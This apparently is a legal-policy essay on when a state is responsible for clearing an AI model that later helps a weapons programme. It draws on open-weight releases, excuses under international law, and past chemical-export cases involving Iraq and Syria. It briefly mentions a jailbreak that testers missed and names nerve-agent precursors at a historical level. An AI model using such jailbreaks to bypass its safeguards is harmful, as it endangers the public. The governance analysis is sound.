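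Poorer countries could lose the most from restrictions on open models. Most governments, universities and startups will never be able to build a leading model from scratch, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on proprietary ones, according to an article in Just Security. The Fable 5 suspension showed that a foreign government can also cut off access to hosted models overnight. If only a few countries restrict publication, users may turn to open models from elsewhere. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter making similar points against broad American restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare.

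A duty to take care before publication need not lead to a general ban on open models. Most models give no serious help with making weapons, and a state could let their developers publish after a brief check. According to an essay in Tech Policy Press, banning open models is a terrible idea, but this does not exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. For a model that comes close to giving serious help, a state could ask the developer to delay publication, offer the weights only to vetted researchers, or train a version without the dangerous material.

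Moonshot tried the last of these with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October. The company removed cyber-related data from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions. The precautions reduced this ability, but only to a limited extent, and K3.1 Pro still outperformed K3.

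AISI later found that K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest. By November, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that performed about as well on those tests as one Anthropic had reserved for selected organisations in June. Leaving out dangerous data is therefore worth requiring, but models should still undergo further tests before publication.

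In July the institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and in December it thought the gap had broadly held. That delay gives software companies time to repair flaws before attackers get the same tools. It would help much less against a new pathogen, because months may not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine widely. A good hacking model also helps defenders. For both reasons, states have a stronger case for refusing publication when a model gives serious help with biological weapons than when it helps with cyberattacks.

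The objection will become harder to answer as models improve. If every leading model can eventually help someone make a pathogen, a rule that blocks only dangerous releases will block all leading releases. Researchers and poorer countries would then lose a great deal. A serious danger of an epidemic would justify that loss, but wealthier states would have good reason to offer poorer countries access to hosted models on fair terms.

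### What a state can still do after publication

A state cannot recall a model's weights once they are public, but it still has a duty to take reasonable measures. Several measures remain available, mostly directed at the people and supplies around the model.

| Measure | What it can achieve | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | Fewer new downloads | Existing copies and uncooperative sites |
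| Duties on cloud providers | Detection or loss of access for some users of very large models | Private hardware, small models and foreign providers |
| Screening of DNA orders | A chance to stop a biological project before laboratory work | Chemical and cyber weapons, and suppliers that do not screen |
| Warning other states | Searches for users and protection of likely targets | Users in states that cannot or will not act |
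| Export controls | Limits on unpublished versions, hardware and expert help | The published weights |

Removing the model from hosting sites takes little time or money, and it works best in the first hours, before many people have copies. Two months later, it would mainly stop casual users. A state should still ask for removal, because a beginner who cannot easily find the model may give up, but it should not assume that removal eliminates the copies people already have.

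Cloud providers can do more when the model is very large. K3's licence requires certain businesses that host it for others to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, so the company should know who many of the larger hosts are. A government could use those agreements to reach the hosts quickly and ask them to block dangerous requests or check their customers. The requirement does not apply to organisations that run the model only for their own use, and a group making a weapon is unlikely to respect a licence. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes requiring providers to identify customers and keep records, which would make such a group easier to catch if it rented computers from one of them.

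American officials and commentators have also discussed making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That would be a poor substitute for a safety rule, because where a model was developed does not determine whether it can help someone make a weapon.

DNA screening can be used whichever model someone used. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, which could stop a group with good instructions from getting the material it needs. Screening works only as well as the least careful supplier the group can find, and the group may try to disguise a sequence or split it between orders. For biological weapons, screening still looks like the most useful measure in the table after a warning, because it applies at a physical step that a language model cannot perform for its user.

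Warnings matter more for open weights than for hosted models because people in any country may be running copies. Their own governments can search their premises, but the developer's government usually cannot. A warning about cyber capability also gives hospitals and power companies a reason to repair their systems sooner.

Export controls cannot recall model weights that have already been published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints. A state could use them to stop a company from sending a foreign laboratory an unpublished specialist version, advanced computing hardware, or engineers to adapt the model. These controls cost money and affect legitimate trade, and according to another article in Just Security, export controls on open models do little to prevent domestic misuse.

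### If Country A's model was published on 1 April

In this variant of the hypothetical case, people have been downloading the model for ten weeks when A receives the researchers' report on 10 June. Restricting the hosted service does not affect their copies.

B would therefore focus on what A did before April. If A knew that the company planned to publish the weights, and A tested the model with its safeguards off and after further training, A has a good defence, because nobody demonstrated the new method until June. If A only counted how often the hosted model refused dangerous questions, it could not rely on its March finding for the April release, because it had not examined the product that people would download.

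The company might have published the weights without telling A. A would say that it had cleared only the hosted model and made no decision about the weights. B would reply that a country with a leading AI company should have required notice of such a release. B's argument seems stronger for a highly capable model, because publication can't be undone and a state can't assess the risk beforehand if it doesn't know about the release.

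After 10 June, A would have to use the remaining measures. Removing the weights from hosting sites on 11 June would have made no difference if the group had downloaded them in May, but it might have delayed the group if it was still looking for a copy on 18 June. If the group rented computers in A, the provider might have been able to identify it, but if it ran the model on its own machines in B, A had little chance of finding it.

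Once the weights are public, the most useful step A could take would be to warn B confidentially. A could have sent a provisional warning on 10 June, marked as unconfirmed, and a fuller one on 24 June. B could then have alerted its police, DNA suppliers and chemical companies. A's silence would be its clearest failure after the weights were published, and having lost control of the model would not excuse it.

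Publication could also weaken B's treaty claims, even as it makes the danger worse. When the company hosts the model, B can argue that part of a biological weapon's development happens on servers in A, but when the group runs its own copy in B, everything after the download happens outside A. B could argue under the Chemical Weapons Convention that the company assisted the group by publishing from A's territory, but on 1 April the company was offering a file to the public and may not have known the group existed. A future AI treaty could avoid this problem by prohibiting the release of dangerous weights.

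A would also point out that Resolution 1540 requires B to prevent weapons development by private groups on its territory. B could reply that it had no reason to search for a group using this model, because A never told it the model was dangerous.

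## Does acting in good faith excuse the state?

Country A would probably tell Country B that it had acted honestly. Its institute believed the test results, its officials wanted to be sure of the danger before they restricted a useful model, and nobody in the government wished B harm. Even if all of this were true, A could still be responsible, because good intentions are not a general excuse under international law.

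A's lawyers would need a more specific argument than "we acted in good faith." Governments tend to conflate three such arguments, although each requires different proof and leads to a different result.

| A's argument | What A would have to show | Result if A succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| "We took proper care" | Its effort met the required standard | No breach of a duty of effort |
| "We had an excuse" | Every condition of a recognised excuse | No responsibility while the excuse lasts, though A may still have to compensate B |
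| "We should owe less" | A legal reason to reduce the sum, such as B's own carelessness | A remains responsible but pays less |

A state that pleads an excuse risks being taken to admit that its conduct would otherwise have been unlawful. The International Court of Justice read Hungary's plea of necessity this way in a dispute about dams on the Danube. If A says that it left the model online to protect its hospitals, B can reply that A has accepted it would normally have had to act. A would do better to argue first that it took proper care, and plead an excuse only as a fallback.

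### Good faith is a duty, not a defence

Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith. This means keeping their promises honestly and reasonably, with regard to the treaty's purpose, and not evading them by tricks. A government that ran a sham test to satisfy a treaty would violate this principle. But Article 26 does not excuse a party that tried honestly to perform a treaty and failed.

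The International Law Commission's Articles list six excuses, and neither good faith nor honest mistake is among them. The six are consent, self-defence, countermeasures (measures taken in response to another state's wrong), force majeure, distress and necessity. James Crawford introduced them in 1999 as general "excuses", for want of a better term, according to the Commission's record *State responsibility*.

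Good faith can still help a state under an obligation of conduct, where honest records and openly stated doubts are evidence of a proper effort. This evidence is not conclusive, because an institute can sincerely believe that two days of written questions are enough to test a model and still be careless.

Good faith hardly helps a state under an obligation of result. If a treaty required A to report a dangerous finding within 14 days and an official honestly misread the deadline, A would be in breach. The bans on assistance might cover only knowing help, in which case a state that helped unknowingly would need no excuse because it would not have broken them.

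A dispute over a deadly mistake made in apparent good faith can end without a ruling on whether good faith is a defence. In 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the ICJ, but the two countries settled in 1996 before the Court could rule. The United States paid compensation for the victims without admitting legal liability.

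### When compliance is impossible

*Force majeure* is an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation. Under Article 23 of the ILC Articles, a state cannot use this excuse if the situation is due to its own conduct or if it accepted the risk.

The France-New Zealand Arbitration Tribunal's *Rainbow Warrior* (1990) shows how little room this leaves for excuses. In July 1985 French agents sank a Greenpeace ship in a New Zealand harbour and killed one of its crew. Two of the agents, Major Mafart and Captain Prieur, pleaded guilty to manslaughter. After the UN Secretary-General mediated, France agreed to keep them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years and not to let them leave "for any reason" without New Zealand's consent, but it took both home early.

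France claimed force majeure when it evacuated Mafart for medical tests in December 1987. The tribunal rejected the claim because force majeure requires "absolute and material impossibility" (copy of the award published by the International Court of Justice, 2024). It does not cover an obligation that has only become harder or more burdensome to perform. By that standard, neither the company's objection to a restriction nor a staff shortage at A's institute would count as force majeure.

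A might instead argue that nobody could have known about the danger in March. The draft article that the tribunal applied did cover a state that could not know it was breaking an obligation because of an outside event. It might have applied to a military pilot who strayed across a border after the plane's instruments failed. The Commission left that wording out of the final version in 2001. It probably would not have helped A anyway, because no outside event caused A's institute to miss the jailbreak when it tested the model.

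Recalling published weights comes closer to true impossibility. Suppose a future treaty required A to recall any dangerous model within 14 days, and thousands of people already had copies. A could not comply, but if it had approved the publication, B would argue that the impossibility was due to A's own conduct and that A had accepted the risk. A would have a better case if thieves had broken into a well-guarded company and put the weights online.

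There is some disagreement about how much a state's own carelessness matters to a plea of force majeure. Besson writes that a state that contributes to force majeure through negligence cannot invoke it. The Commission's commentary still allows the plea if the state contributed unwittingly, through something done in good faith that looks wrong only in hindsight, as long as the event was no less unforeseen as a result. This is one of the few places where good faith counts directly towards an excuse. It might help A if the company had followed the best security practice of the day and thieves got in anyway.

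### Distress, and why France won only in part

France's excuse of *distress* partly succeeded. Distress covers an official who has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. The tribunal extended it to serious threats to health and set three conditions: the emergency had to be extreme and genuine, France had to return to compliance as soon as it ended, and France had to try in good faith to get New Zealand's consent.

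The tribunal held by two votes to one that Mafart's evacuation met the test. New Zealand wanted its own doctor to examine him first, but France would not let a New Zealand military aircraft land on Hao. The majority blamed neither side for this. The problem had arisen over a weekend, between capitals with half a day's time difference. The New Zealand doctor who saw Mafart in Paris agreed that he needed tests unavailable on the island. Sir Kenneth Keith dissented because he saw no need to act so urgently.

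The emergency was over by 12 February 1988, and all three arbitrators found France in breach from then on because it did not send Mafart back. France argued that he was unfit for overseas service under its military rules. The tribunal answered that the agreement required him only to be on the island, not to do military work there.

France lost completely on Prieur. She was pregnant, and the two governments had agreed that a New Zealand doctor would examine her on Hao on 6 May 1988. On 5 May France announced that her father was dying and that she had to come home. Her plane left an hour after France told New Zealand's ambassador that the decision was final. The tribunal accepted her father's illness as a humanitarian reason worth considering, but found unanimously that France had not tried in good faith to obtain New Zealand's consent.

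The excuse therefore required more than good faith, and it lasted only as long as the emergency. An AI dispute would rarely meet the other conditions. A could plead distress by arguing that doctors in a state hospital needed the model to treat patients in their care. But under Article 24 of the ILC Articles, distress does not apply if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater peril, and leaving a model available to people who want nerve agents could easily create one.

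### When delay protects something else

Necessity is the most plausible excuse for delaying a recall, because recalls can hurt people. The Danube case is the main test of this excuse. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams. In 1989 Hungary stopped its share of the work and later abandoned it, arguing that the dams would damage wildlife and endanger Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an "essential interest" of Hungary, but rejected the excuse.

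Hungary's main difficulty was proof. The Court held that neither serious uncertainty about a danger nor "mere apprehension" of it is enough to establish a peril. A distant peril can count as imminent only if it is certain and inevitable. In June 1989, a committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported that the environmental effects could not yet be evaluated and had asked for at least five years of monitoring.

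Hungary could also have put gravel back into the river below the dam to protect the riverbed, or purified river water for Budapest. The Court said the higher cost of purification did not settle the matter. Hungary had also helped create the situation it complained of. It had asked for slower work in 1983, mainly for economic reasons, and for faster work in 1989, three months before it suspended construction.

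Suppose that on 24 June, the day A confirms the danger, a power company in A is using the model to defend the electricity grid against a cyberattack, and A leaves the model online for everyone. To rely on necessity, A would need evidence from that day of a real attack and of what would happen without the model. A minister's general worry about the grid would not be enough, for the same reason that Hungary's uncertainties were not. The plea would also fail if A could have blocked everyone else or moved the power company to a different model, even at much greater expense.

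B plainly has an essential interest of its own in protection from a chemical attack. If A had encouraged its power companies to depend on one model with no replacement, B could also argue that A had contributed to the emergency. So necessity might justify a delay of a day or two for one essential user, but it would be very hard to justify 14 days of access for the general public on the same ground.

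A might not be able to plead necessity in a case about chemical weapons. A treaty can exclude that excuse, and B could reasonably argue that the Chemical Weapons Convention does so, because its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to assist a banned activity. Article VII, on controlling private people, does not contain those words, so A would have a stronger argument that it can plead necessity under that article.

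Hungary also argued that the early studies had been inadequate and that science in the 1970s could not fully evaluate the project. The Court answered that Hungary had presumably known the situation as people then understood it when it signed the treaty. A could face the same answer if it used immature uplift testing as an excuse, because it knew in March that the tests were imperfect and cleared the model anyway. The same immaturity helps A to argue that it took proper care, since a court judges care by the knowledge of the time, but A could lose this argument by confusing it with the excuse.

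### Who pays when an excuse succeeds?

Article 27 of the ILC Articles limits what a state gains from an excuse. The duty to comply returns when the excuse ends, which is why France had to send Mafart back. The article also leaves open whether the state must compensate others for material loss. The Commission did not list the cases in which compensation is due, but it worried that without the possibility of compensation, a state might protect its own interests at the expense of an innocent state. Hungary accepted that it would still have owed its partner compensation if its plea of necessity had succeeded.

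If A had a valid reason to keep the grid's defences running for two days, and the group in B used those two days to finish a nerve agent, A would have done no wrong. But A would have protected its own power supply in a way that harmed B, so B would have a strong claim for compensation, although Article 27 does not guarantee it.

A state without an excuse cannot expect to owe less because it acted in good faith. France's representative told the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal that France's arguments covered circumstances that "attenuate" illegality as well as those that exclude it, but the ILC Articles have no list of mitigating circumstances. Compensation depends mainly on the victim's loss, not on how badly the wrongdoer behaved. Besson notes that a state's intentional or negligent contribution to its own injury affects what it can recover, but does not clear the other state of responsibility.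 For example, if A had warned B on 24 June and B had filed the warning without reading it, B might recover less.

### Relying on someone else's test

A may have relied on the developer, another government or an international body instead of testing the model thoroughly itself. Reliance is not a separate excuse, so it helps A only if it shows that A's own effort was reasonable. If A owed B a particular result rather than reasonable effort, A would remain responsible even if everyone it relied on had lied.

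A developer might run four biology trials, find serious uplift in one, and give A only the other three. A's reliance on those results is reasonable if it had the legal power to demand every result, used that power, checked some of the findings itself and saw nothing suspicious. If the developer's files skip trial three and nobody at the institute asks about it, A has been careless as well as deceived. A country that does not punish companies for hiding such results would also struggle to argue that it had done enough to get them.

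A country without its own institute can act responsibly by relying on another government's assessment. But it should see the methods and results, not just a press release, and confirm that the tests covered the model version and the danger in question. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 covered only cyber capabilities, so a government that cited it as evidence about biological weapons would have no excuse.

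A similar failure has already happened in aviation. Many regulators relied heavily on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the American regulator about part of the flight-control system. It is hard to call a small country careless for trusting the approval before the first crash. But China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the United States did. Reliance that is reasonable at first can quickly become unreasonable, so a state that relies on another's finding still has to watch for evidence against it.

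If a future AI agency certifies the model, and B sits on the council that votes for the certificate, B might be unable to complain later that the model should never have been released. International law sometimes holds a state to a position that others have relied on. In 1962 the ICJ ruled that Thailand could no longer dispute a map that put the Preah Vihear temple in Cambodia, partly because Thailand had accepted the map for decades without objecting.

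By analogy, if B saw all the test data and voted for the certificate, it would struggle to argue that A was careless to accept the same data. B could still bring other claims, because it accepted a finding about only one version of the model on the evidence then available, and did not agree that A could ignore later warnings. If A had withheld results from the agency, A could hardly hold B to a vote cast without them. Countries outside the agency would keep all their claims, because they made no such commitment.

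A could not use the agency to escape its duties either. Under the Commission's 2011 articles on international organisations, a member state can be responsible if it evades an obligation by causing the organisation to do something the state is not allowed to do. If A pressed the agency to certify a model that A knew was dangerous, the certificate would be evidence against A.

### Excuses that lawmakers have written down

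Treaty drafters can write a specific excuse instead of relying on the general ones. Article 139(2) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, covers states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. If a company breaks the rules, its sponsor is not liable for the damage provided the sponsor has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance.

The seabed chamber said in 2011 that a sponsor must have laws, regulations and administrative measures in place and must enforce them. A contract with the company is not enough. The chamber also noticed that if the sponsor has done everything required and the company cannot pay in full, nobody covers the rest of the damage. It suggested a trust fund to fill this gap. Other treaties already use something similar, and Besson points out that their compensation schemes for marine pollution do not depend on anyone's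 fault.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 offers a different model for dealing with unknown defects. It governs claims by injured people against companies, so it would not decide a dispute between A and B, but it expressly covers software. A producer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the producer's control. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

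That test is demanding because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the producer happened to know. An adviser to the EU's highest court, discussing the same defence in an older directive, said a European producer would not have to know about work that a researcher in Manchuria published only in Chinese in a local journal. That example is less convincing now because an AI model can find and translate an obscure paper in minutes, so a testing institute would have fewer excuses for missing one.

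EU countries may also keep existing laws that deny the defence, and may deny it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies this. Under the older directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. An AI treaty could similarly limit the defence, for example by allowing it for cyber capabilities but not for help with contagious pathogens.

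### A conditional protection for AI

An AI treaty could combine these ideas in a clause that protects a state from responsibility for a mistaken clearance. In outline, the state would have to prove four things:

1. **Full disclosure.** Before release it gave the other parties, in confidence, its test methods, results and known gaps, and it passed on contrary evidence afterwards.
2. **Competent testing.** Its tests matched the best methods accessible at the time, with the model's safeguards on and off.
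3. **Continued monitoring.** A named body watched for new evidence, and the developer had a legal duty to report misuse.
4. **Prompt action.** It secured a narrow block within three days of a credible warning and decided on wider restrictions within 14 days.

The clause would protect the state only while the state met all four conditions, just as France's excuse for Mafart ended when the emergency did. It would not cover a state that itself used the model to help a weapons programme.

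If the treaty required only proper effort, the clause would add little except certainty, because a careful state would not be in breach anyway. The clause would change much more in a treaty that made states guarantee safe models. It would in effect turn the guarantee into a duty of effort, and the clearing state would have to prove it had met that duty. That seems fair, since A, not B, holds the records.

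Governments might test lightly to stay ignorant of dangers. The clause addresses the most blatant form of this by denying protection to a state that skips competent tests. A state that tests well and finds a danger keeps its protection as long as it discloses the finding and acts on it.

The clause still gives A a reason to meet the standard and go no further. Suppose the accepted methods would miss a certain danger, and A's scientists have an idea for a better test. If A runs the test and finds the danger, it has to restrict a profitable model. If A doesn't run it and someone else finds the danger later, the clause protects A. Disclosure could make this worse by discouraging staff from writing down their doubts.

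Drafters could reduce the problem by letting other parties propose tests. If B asked A to try a particular method before release and A refused without a good reason, A would lose its protection. Drafters could also give outside researchers a right to access models for testing. Both steps would make it harder for governments to control what they learn, though neither would make them want to learn more. The clause would still leave victims without compensation when a state had done everything right, so it would need a fund paid for by developers or by the states that host them.

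### Country A before and after the warning

A needs no excuse for its conduct before 10 June if it was careful and kept watching for new evidence. Its honesty is then just part of the evidence of its effort. Good faith helps A very little if it was careless, because none of the listed excuses covers a sincere but careless mistake.

Honest doubt about the researchers' report might explain why A spent time checking it, but A cannot plead force majeure, because it was able to act. The company ran the model on its own computers, so the restriction of 8 July was just as possible in June. Necessity could apply only to a specific emergency that A had evidence of at the time, and nothing in the case suggests one.

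After 24 June, A can no longer claim even honest doubt. If A delayed further because the company was building a more precise filter, it should present this as evidence of proper care. If it pleaded necessity instead, B would likely ask why A had not imposed a cruder block in the meantime.

The proposed clause would not excuse A either. Even if A had been careful, the clause would have protected it for the March clearance only until 13 June, when the three days for a narrow block ran out. The group started using the model on 20 June, so all the help it received came after the protection had ended.

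## How have states been treated when exports they approved fed chemical weapons programmes?

States have made mistakes like Country A's before. They allowed companies to sell chemicals and factory equipment that had ordinary uses, and the buyers turned out to be making nerve agents or mustard gas. These sales led to parliamentary inquiries, prosecutions and stricter export laws, but no international court has held a supplier state responsible for such a sale.

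"Approved" is too strong a word for many of the sales, because often no official had to decide anything.

| Export | Government's decision before the sale | Later link to chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and chemical plants, West Germany to Iraq, from 1975 | None, because the law required no licence | Delivered to Samarra, the centre of Iraq's programme |
| Nerve-agent ingredients, Britain to Syria, 1983–86 | None, because no controls applied | Probably used |
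| Ventilation fans, Britain to Syria, 2003 | Officials found too little reason to refuse | Apparently diverted to a weapons facility |
| Dual-use chemical, Britain to Syria, 2004–10 | Five licences | No diversion officially reported |
| Sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride, Britain to Syria, 2012 | Two licences, later revoked | Never shipped |

### German equipment in Iraq

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran during their 1980–1988 war. In March 1984, UN experts reported that Iraq had used mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, and the nerve agent tabun. The same month, The New York Times reported American suspicions that Iraq had made its nerve gas with equipment from Karl Kolb, a West German laboratory supplier.

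The West German government may have been warned in November 1983 about German firms supplying Iraq. In the Congressional Record's *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex* (1989), a US senator reported hearing that the State Department had sent Bonn a diplomatic note about the firms that month. In late February 1984, the West German government ordered an audit of Karl Kolb and a related firm, Pilot Plant.

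The government gave the results to Green members of parliament that summer, in the Bundestag's *Herstellung chemischer Waffen im Ausland mit chemischen Anlagen deutscher Firmen* (1984). Since 1975 the firms had delivered seven glass laboratory plants and two plants for making pesticide ingredients to Iraq's State Establishment for Pesticide Production. German law required a licence only for equipment "specially constructed" to make chemical warfare agents, and these were catalogue goods. The government had therefore seen no reason to check at export whether the plants could make weapons.

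The auditors, who included a government chemist, found no violation of the law. The government concluded that the plants could not directly produce nerve gas, because Iraq would need further elaborate equipment. But the government's evidence that the laboratory plants were for developing pesticides came from the companies' own records. According to the members' questions, American officials considered the equipment essential to Iraq's weapons production, and Pilot Plant's own manager could not rule out that Iraq would use it to make poison gas.

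By September the government sounded less sure, acknowledging in the Bundestag's *Bemühungen um Inspektion chemischer Anlagen im Irak* (1984) that it had not yet been able to establish exactly what the plants and laboratories did. It wanted German experts to inspect them, but the experts could not enter Iraq without Iraq's consent. The July finding resembles a government clearing an AI model based on the developer's documents, without ever having examined the model in use.

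Bonn had meanwhile changed the law twice. From 15 May 1984 it required licences for five chemicals and promised to refuse a licence if it suspected a non-civilian use. One of the five was thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that is also used in inks and dyes. On 6 August it extended licensing to certain chemical plants, so any further deliveries by Karl Kolb needed permission. By then, about nine months had passed since the American note, if the senator's information was right, and more than five months since the audit began.

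According to a summary of German policy on acamedia.info, the August rule was aimed especially at Karl Kolb's exports to Samarra, but the company won in court. By November 1990, about two years after the war ended, several people had been arrested in the Kolb case, according to a question recorded in the Bundestag (1990).

German firms also helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in the 1980s. For more than five years, West German intelligence believed that Libya had a chemical weapons plant with German equipment at a different site, near Abu Kammash. It formally retracted this on 13 October 1988, according to The Trench (2018), a website on chemical and biological disarmament. The suspicions about Rabta were correct. Governments hesitate to act on such warnings because stopping every suspected sale would punish some innocent companies, but a government that ignored the next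 warning because of the false alarm would have missed a real weapons plant.

### The trader who went to prison

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. West Germany's licensing rule did not stop him, because he could obtain the chemical elsewhere. In December 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An appeal court raised this to 17 years in 2007, and the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it to 16 and a half in 2009.

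The case depended largely on what van Anraat knew. The courts found that he knew the chemical would be used to make mustard gas, but acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent. A trader who had honestly believed that Iraq wanted the chemical for textiles would have had a strong defence.

His conviction did not make the Netherlands responsible. The courts were judging a private person under criminal law, and nobody asked them whether Dutch officials should have stopped him. Prosecuting a supplier helps to show that a state takes its duties seriously, but this trial came some twenty years after the sales, too late to prevent the attacks. A prosecutor could bring a similar case against the managers of an AI company that knowingly helped a weapons maker.

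### Lists, and controls that depend on knowledge

Iraq's purchases showed that one country's export controls were of little use if a buyer could go to another country. In 1985 Australia brought several governments together to coordinate their export rules. Members of the resulting Australia Group agree on common lists of chemicals and equipment, which each member enforces through its own law. The group is an informal arrangement, not a treaty, so a member that fails to control a listed item does not breach international law for that reason alone.

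Britain was an original member, and later found that its companies had supplied Syria while its controls were still incomplete. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it had to declare its programme, including the states from which it had obtained goods. That declaration is confidential, but Britain also searched its own files. On 9 July 2014 the foreign secretary, William Hague, told Parliament what the files suggested:

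- British companies exported several hundred tonnes of dimethyl phosphite to Syria in 1983, and several hundred more in 1985.
- They exported several hundred tonnes of trimethyl phosphite in 1986.
- A smaller quantity of hydrogen fluoride reached Syria through a third country, also in 1986.

These chemicals have legitimate uses, including in plastics and medicines. They can also be used to make the nerve agent sarin, and the two phosphites can be used to make another, VX. Hague judged it likely that Syria had used the British exports to make nerve agents.

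No British or international rule controlled the chemicals in the early 1980s. Britain began to control dimethyl phosphite in July 1985 but did not control the other two until June 1986. For those eleven months, a buyer who could no longer freely get one phosphite could ask for the other, which serves the same purpose. An AI developer has a similar problem if it blocks one jailbreak but leaves a close variant working.

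Hague said that knowledge of these exports, together with concern about Iraq, had helped prompt the tighter controls. Officials therefore seem to have known about at least some of the sales within a few years, although Hague did not say exactly what they knew when each shipment left. The public did not get this account until 2014.

Lists of controlled goods will always miss something, so governments added catch-all controls. The European Union adopted common catch-all rules in 1994. Under these, an exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that unlisted goods may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If the exporter already knows of such a purpose, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Britain's Export Control Act 2002 also allows controls on unlisted goods believed to be for weapons of mass destruction. The American order against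 Fable 5 used a related kind of notice.

Under these rules, a pump that could be exported freely can start to need a licence once the government learns who wants it. An AI rule could work the same way. Most people would have ordinary access, but there would be a duty to stop and report once the company or the state learned that a user wanted a weapon. This would be fairer than banning a useful model, but it would catch only the users whose purposes someone discovers.

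### Two British decisions that look like clearances

The 2003 ventilation fans case is the closest match to Country A's clearance. The fans were not on a control list, but the exporter asked the government about them. Officials considered the sale under licensing procedures and found insufficient grounds to refuse it. Syria then appears to have diverted the fans to a chemical weapons facility.

By then Britain was bound by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids assistance to "anyone". Foreign governments had long suspected Syria of having chemical weapons, and the West German government had told its parliament in 1984 that a plant for chemical warfare agents, unlike a pesticide plant, needs a high flow of air and effective exhaust filters. Ventilation equipment for Syria therefore deserved a careful look. But almost any large building needs fans, so this does not show that officials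 knew these fans would go to a weapons facility. To judge their effort, a court would need to see what intelligence they had, what they asked about the buyer and why they accepted the answers.

The fluoride licences are better documented because they became a political scandal. Sodium fluoride and potassium fluoride have ordinary industrial uses but can also be used to make sarin. Britain licensed the export of both to Syria in January 2012, when the country was already in civil war. The UK government defended the decision in its *Statement on exports to Syria* (2013), published on 2 September 2013, less than two weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The government said the exporter and the recipient had shown that the chemicals were for finishing aluminium for showers and window frames.

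Britain revoked both licences in July 2012, after new sanctions took effect on 17 June, and the exporter never shipped the chemicals to Syria. The government said this showed that "the system works". That is only partly convincing, because the stated reason for the revocation was the change in sanctions, not a discovery that officials had misjudged the buyer in January. Revocation also would not have brought the chemicals back if the exporter had shipped them in February.

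A member told the House of Commons that Parliament's arms export committees had begun examining the licences well before the sarin attack (Hansard, 2013). The committees found seven licences, the two from 2012 and five that the previous government had granted between July 2004 and May 2010. In the UK Parliament's *MPs call for tightening over arms exports for external repression* (2014), they called the five earlier approvals "highly questionable" and the two later ones "irresponsible", because the civil war had already started.

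The committees complained that they could not report fully to the House. The government would name the companies only if the committees promised to question them in private, and they eventually heard from two of the three companies that way. An injured foreign state would probably have received even less information.

"Irresponsible" was a political judgment, and the committees did not decide whether Britain had broken international law. Under the Srebrenica approach, the 2012 licences could not have breached a duty to prevent weapons assistance, because no chemicals were delivered. The fans caused much less scandal but are legally more serious, because Syria received them and apparently misused them.

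### Did any state bring a claim?

No state is publicly known to have taken a supplier state to an international court for letting private companies sell goods that fed a chemical weapons programme. The nearest example is a diplomatic protest. The International Law Commission records that in 1984 Iran complained that Britain was giving Iraq financial and military aid, allegedly including chemical weapons. Britain denied having any chemical weapons or supplying them to Iraq. The complaint was about aid from the state itself, so we can learn little from it about civilian goods sold by private firms.

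Iran was willing to protest to London, but it seems to have been quieter with West Germany. Green members asked whether the suspicions about German equipment had come up in the foreign minister's recent talks with Iranian representatives, and the government said they had not. Iran may have raised them at other times.

The members also asked whether West Germany would itself be violating the 1925 Geneva Protocol if Iraq misused German plants. The government refused to answer a hypothetical question. It had a fairly strong defence, because the protocol bans using chemical weapons but not helping to make them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which does ban such help, did not enter into force until 1997.

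Other governments did not press the point either. In February 1991 a member of the House of Lords asked what Britain was doing to find out how far German firms had helped Iraq's weapons programmes. The minister replied that this was "a matter for the German Government" and noted that Germany had prosecuted a number of companies (Hansard, 1991). Britain had reasons to be tactful. Germany was an ally, and British companies had sold nerve-agent ingredients to Syria a few years earlier, so if Britain had demanded strict responsibility for suppliers, it might have had to answer for its own exporters.

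States can also settle such matters politically. When Iraqi missiles hit Israel in early 1991, many Israelis were angry that German companies had helped Iraq's weapons programmes. Germany promised emergency aid and later helped pay for submarines for Israel's navy. It offered both as support for a friendly country, not as compensation for a legal wrong.

The lack of court claims has several possible explanations, with different legal consequences. In the 1980s there may often have been no breach, because no treaty banned assistance with chemical weapons. For later sales, claimants may have lacked proof, since Syria's list of suppliers is confidential and Britain would not publicly name the exporters. An injured state may also have had no court available, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In Syria the victims were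 mostly the buyer's own citizens, and their government was unlikely to bring a claim on their behalf.

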